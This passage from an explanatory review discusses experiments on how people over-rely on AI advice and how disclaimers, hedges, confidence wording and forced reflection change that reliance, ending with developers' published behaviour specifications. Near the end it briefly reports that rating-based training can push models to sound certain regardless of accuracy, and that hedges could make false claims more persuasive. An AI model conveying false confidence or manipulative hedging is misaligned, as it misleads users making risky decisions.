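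The researchers made up the labels to control the error rate. About 90% were right in the first three blocks of 24 images. Accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, and went back to 90% for the last three. Each task ran once in a laboratory and once online, which made four experiments.

Everyone learned that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. One group heard simply that they should use its labels. The other group also heard that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious. The counts in the paper give these results:

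| | Told to be sceptical | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the label when it was right | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Accepted the label when it was wrong | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Right answers from copying every label | 79.7% | 79.7% |

Participants had been right about two-thirds of the time without labels, so the advice helped both groups a lot. But neither group did better than someone who copied every label, even though the labels in one block were right less than half the time.

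Peters and Scharlau analysed the answers with signal detection theory, estimating each person's d′ and threshold (c):

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The usual method gives one best value of d′ for each person. The study's Bayesian version starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it as the answers come in, treating each person as a variation on the group average. This suited the data because only a fifth of the labels were wrong. The method has less data for the wrongly labelled images, so its range of plausible values stays wider for them.

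With the labels, d′ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group (plausible range 0.78 to 0.93) and by 0.89 in the neutral group (0.82 to 0.95). These ranges overlap so much that "no effect" is a fairer description than the abstract's claim of worse performance in the sceptical group, and the discussion section comes close to this conclusion. One of the four experiments showed a benefit from the instruction to be sceptical.

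Correct labels raised d′ slightly less in the sceptical group than in the neutral group, and the range for that difference excludes zero. Wrong labels lowered d′ by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the neutral group, a difference that could easily be chance. The instruction may therefore have made people use good advice slightly less without clearly protecting them from bad advice.

The paper's abstract says people reported more trust after the labels got worse, but its results, discussion and conclusion all report less trust and more distrust. The printed coefficients don't resolve the contradiction, because the one for trust is positive, which would normally mean a rise given the weights the paper lists. A fall is more plausible after a run of errors, and the data are public, so someone could check.

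People kept using the labels as before, regardless of how they felt. In both groups, d′ was about 2.0 before the bad stretch, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. Participants who reported more trust gained more from correct labels and lost more from incorrect ones, as the dermatologists did.

Peters and Scharlau could not explain why the four experiments differed. They had not expected a large effect from an instruction that people heard only at the start, and they suggest that distrust may help only those who know enough to judge which advice to distrust. That fits Guo and colleagues' distinction between following an aid too often and following it in the wrong cases. An instruction to be sceptical might stop people from following an aid too often, but it doesn't help them identify which labels to doubt.

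### Notices that stay on the screen

A notice may work better if people can see it while they decide. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three remedies for over-reliance on a language model's answers to law-school admission questions: a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of uncertain parts of the answer, and a response that left the answer implicit. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, and it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The other two made people rely more on themselves, but also tended to discourage them from following good advice.

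Oddly, the same fixed sentence helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Perhaps it made them read the questions more carefully, which helps when a careful reader can work out the answer. On a second task, which the researchers scored by weight of advice, none of the three remedies improved appropriate reliance.

Other evidence on disclaimers is discouraging. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which showing users a disclaimer before they talked to a chatbot did not change their attitudes to its answers. The reference list of *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* includes a 2026 randomised trial with its result in the title, '"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail'.

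### "I'm not sure, but"

Unlike a disclaimer, a hedge can apply to one answer and not the next. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 Americans, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers few lay people would know. Participants could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot.

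For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another group, the hedges were impersonal ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
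| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The group without AI still scored highest, mainly because of the questions the AI got wrong. People without AI answered 65% of those correctly, compared with 33% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

How often people searched for themselves probably explains much of this. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 93% of questions without the AI, but only 19% with unhedged AI answers. In the first-person group, the rate was 34% for hedged answers and 23% for the rest, so the hedges led some people to search. This group also did better than the unhedged group on wrong answers that carried no hedge (44% against 33%), which suggests that seeing a few hedges made them warier of the whole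 system.

People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, which is a commercial drawback. They rated their willingness at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no hedges. Most participants took a hedge to mean that the system could not find a good answer. A few thought it was there to avoid liability, which would be a reason to ignore it.

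The results allow a rough estimate of when a hedge is worth adding. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If w is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, hedging improves accuracy when

8.4 × w > 3.0 × (1 − w)

or when w is above about 26%. In the experiment it was about 50%, so the hedges had an easy test. But this counts both kinds of error equally. If accepting a wrong answer is a thousand times as bad as rejecting a right one, as in the mushroom example, a hedge is worthwhile once one hedged answer in 2,800 is wrong. An app that followed this rule would hedge almost every all-clear. Kim and colleagues hedged only half of the answers, so their experiment cannot show whether people would still notice a hedge that never went away.

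The exact wording also affects reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that opened with each of many phrases. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

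Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were much less sensitive to wording. Even after a first-person hedge, they gave the same answer as the AI about 73% of the time, though some would have reached that answer anyway. The hedge was also followed by a full response with links, and a substantial answer can outweigh doubt expressed in its first sentence.

### What the wording leaves out

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared on the answers most likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether language models contain the information needed to place them there. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Developers can read these probabilities, but users normally see only the text.

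The experiments involved 301 people and three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities in two ways.

Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researchers grouped the answers by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, if people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. Readers had a much larger calibration error than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers were overconfident.

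The other measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence ratings would score 0.5.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading its explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

If confidence follows normal distributions, 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 and 0.59 to about 0.3, so most of the information about which answers to doubt did not reach the reader.

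Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was lowest with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A", higher with a short explanation and highest with a long one. A chatbot that adds three paragraphs about a rash may therefore increase people's trust in its answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

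Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write unsure, somewhat sure and sure versions of each explanation. They then selected the cases where the version a participant saw happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, participants' confidence was more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, so no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

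Better-informed confidence did not lead to better decisions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one, and most had no expertise in the subjects.

Asking a model how confident it is does not solve the problem either. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence is less accurate than its internal probabilities. In its triage test, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

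### Making people think before they see the advice

A tool can also withhold its advice until the user has thought about the question. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. These measures are meant to interrupt the habit of judging an aid once and then accepting everything it produces.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Depending on the forcing design, people had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion,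 wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Accuracy across all meals barely improved. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the averages imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The forcing designs seem to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs.

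They describe a trade-off in which people liked a design less the better it protected them, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex. Average ratings of trust and of willingness to use the system often were slightly lower for these designs, but the differences could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a product team that chose between designs by user ratings could easily pick the riskier one.

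Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to check whether the benefit varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy it got the whole decision right 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups gained about equally on the easier measure of finding the right ingredient. The benefit may depend on motivation mainly when a task has several steps.

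A pause does not guarantee useful thought. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that the researchers had primed with plausible false information. The habits that distinguished heavy over-reliers included copying whole paragraphs, skipping the step of understanding the task, and accepting false information despite hesitating over it. To separate delay from thought, *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares unlocking the AI after the user has engaged with the task to unlocking it after a similar wait.

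The same paper cites a 2026 experiment in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when they had enough time. This is a reason for safety aids to delay reassurance but not warnings. A mushroom app could ask the user to examine the base of the stem before it displays a reassuring result, because the user loses nothing by waiting. A symptom checker should never delay advice to call an ambulance.

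In self-triage, where people are often certain of their wrong answers, deciding before seeing the AI's advice may also make a warning harder to accept. A button that reveals advice on request doesn't help people who see no reason to press it.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be especially clear when the stakes are high. It prefers a confident answer to a hedged one when the answer is right, and a hedged one when it is wrong. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also considers needless caveats a real drawback, and accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection.

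The experiments support matching words to confidence, but that is not enough for dangerous choices. The mushroom app in the earlier example could truthfully call a mushroom it clears "almost certainly edible", and most people would take that as permission to eat it. But 1.2% of the mushrooms it clears are poisonous, about 12 times the acceptable risk even if a poisoning is only a thousand times as bad as a wasted mushroom. OpenAI's test works better here, because a 1.2% chance of poison should change what the forager does.

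Avoiding needless caveats also matters, as the calls to French poison centres about yoghurt showed. A model that can tell trivial risks from serious ones can leave out those caveats and still warn people about serious risks.

It is harder to measure whether people would endorse their reliance on an AI on reflection than whether they enjoy it. In the meal experiment, liking the system went with worse decisions when the AI was wrong. Training may add to this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues point to evidence that people who rate models' answers often prefer confident-sounding ones, right or wrong, and that reward systems built from these ratings favour certainty over accuracy. A developer can therefore publish a rule that its model should express uncertainty honestly and still train the model not to follow it.

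### Vigilance, information or options

Researchers disagree about where to intervene, and some would start with the user. Peters and Scharlau argue that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, so a person can willingly use an AI and still double-check it. Their own data neither support nor contradict this, since people who reported more trust reported less distrust, perhaps because the study measured each with a single question. Ibrahim and colleagues also see a place for education, including games and plain summaries of how well a model performs, but they expect diminishing returns if the product encourages people to accept its answers. They add that errors become harder to detect as AI improves, because the wrong answers sound more convincing. Checking also catches errors less often, which makes it harder to stay vigilant.

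Others would improve the information users receive. This could help because readers respond to wording, and models contain usable information about their own errors that their explanations leave out. Kim and colleagues still advise regulators against a blanket requirement to express uncertainty. They want developers to test the exact words on users first, and warn that someone could use hedges to make false claims more persuasive.

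Decision aids could also give users a way to check uncertain advice. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, and hedges improved their answers. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only the model's answer and their own knowledge, and better-matched wording did not improve their decisions. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but uncertainty wording is plausibly more useful to people who can check the advice elsewhere. When their advice is uncertain, a mushroom app could list nearby experts and a symptom checker could offer a same-day appointment.

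Offering people more options also costs more than wording answers more carefully, because somebody has to examine the mushrooms and staff the appointments. If the tool refers everyone to an expert, people in real danger will wait longer. No experiment described here compared the approaches directly, and participants risked at most a small bonus. A better test would give people hedged or unhedged answers, with or without an expert to consult, and record how often they followed bad advice and how often they called the expert unnecessarily.
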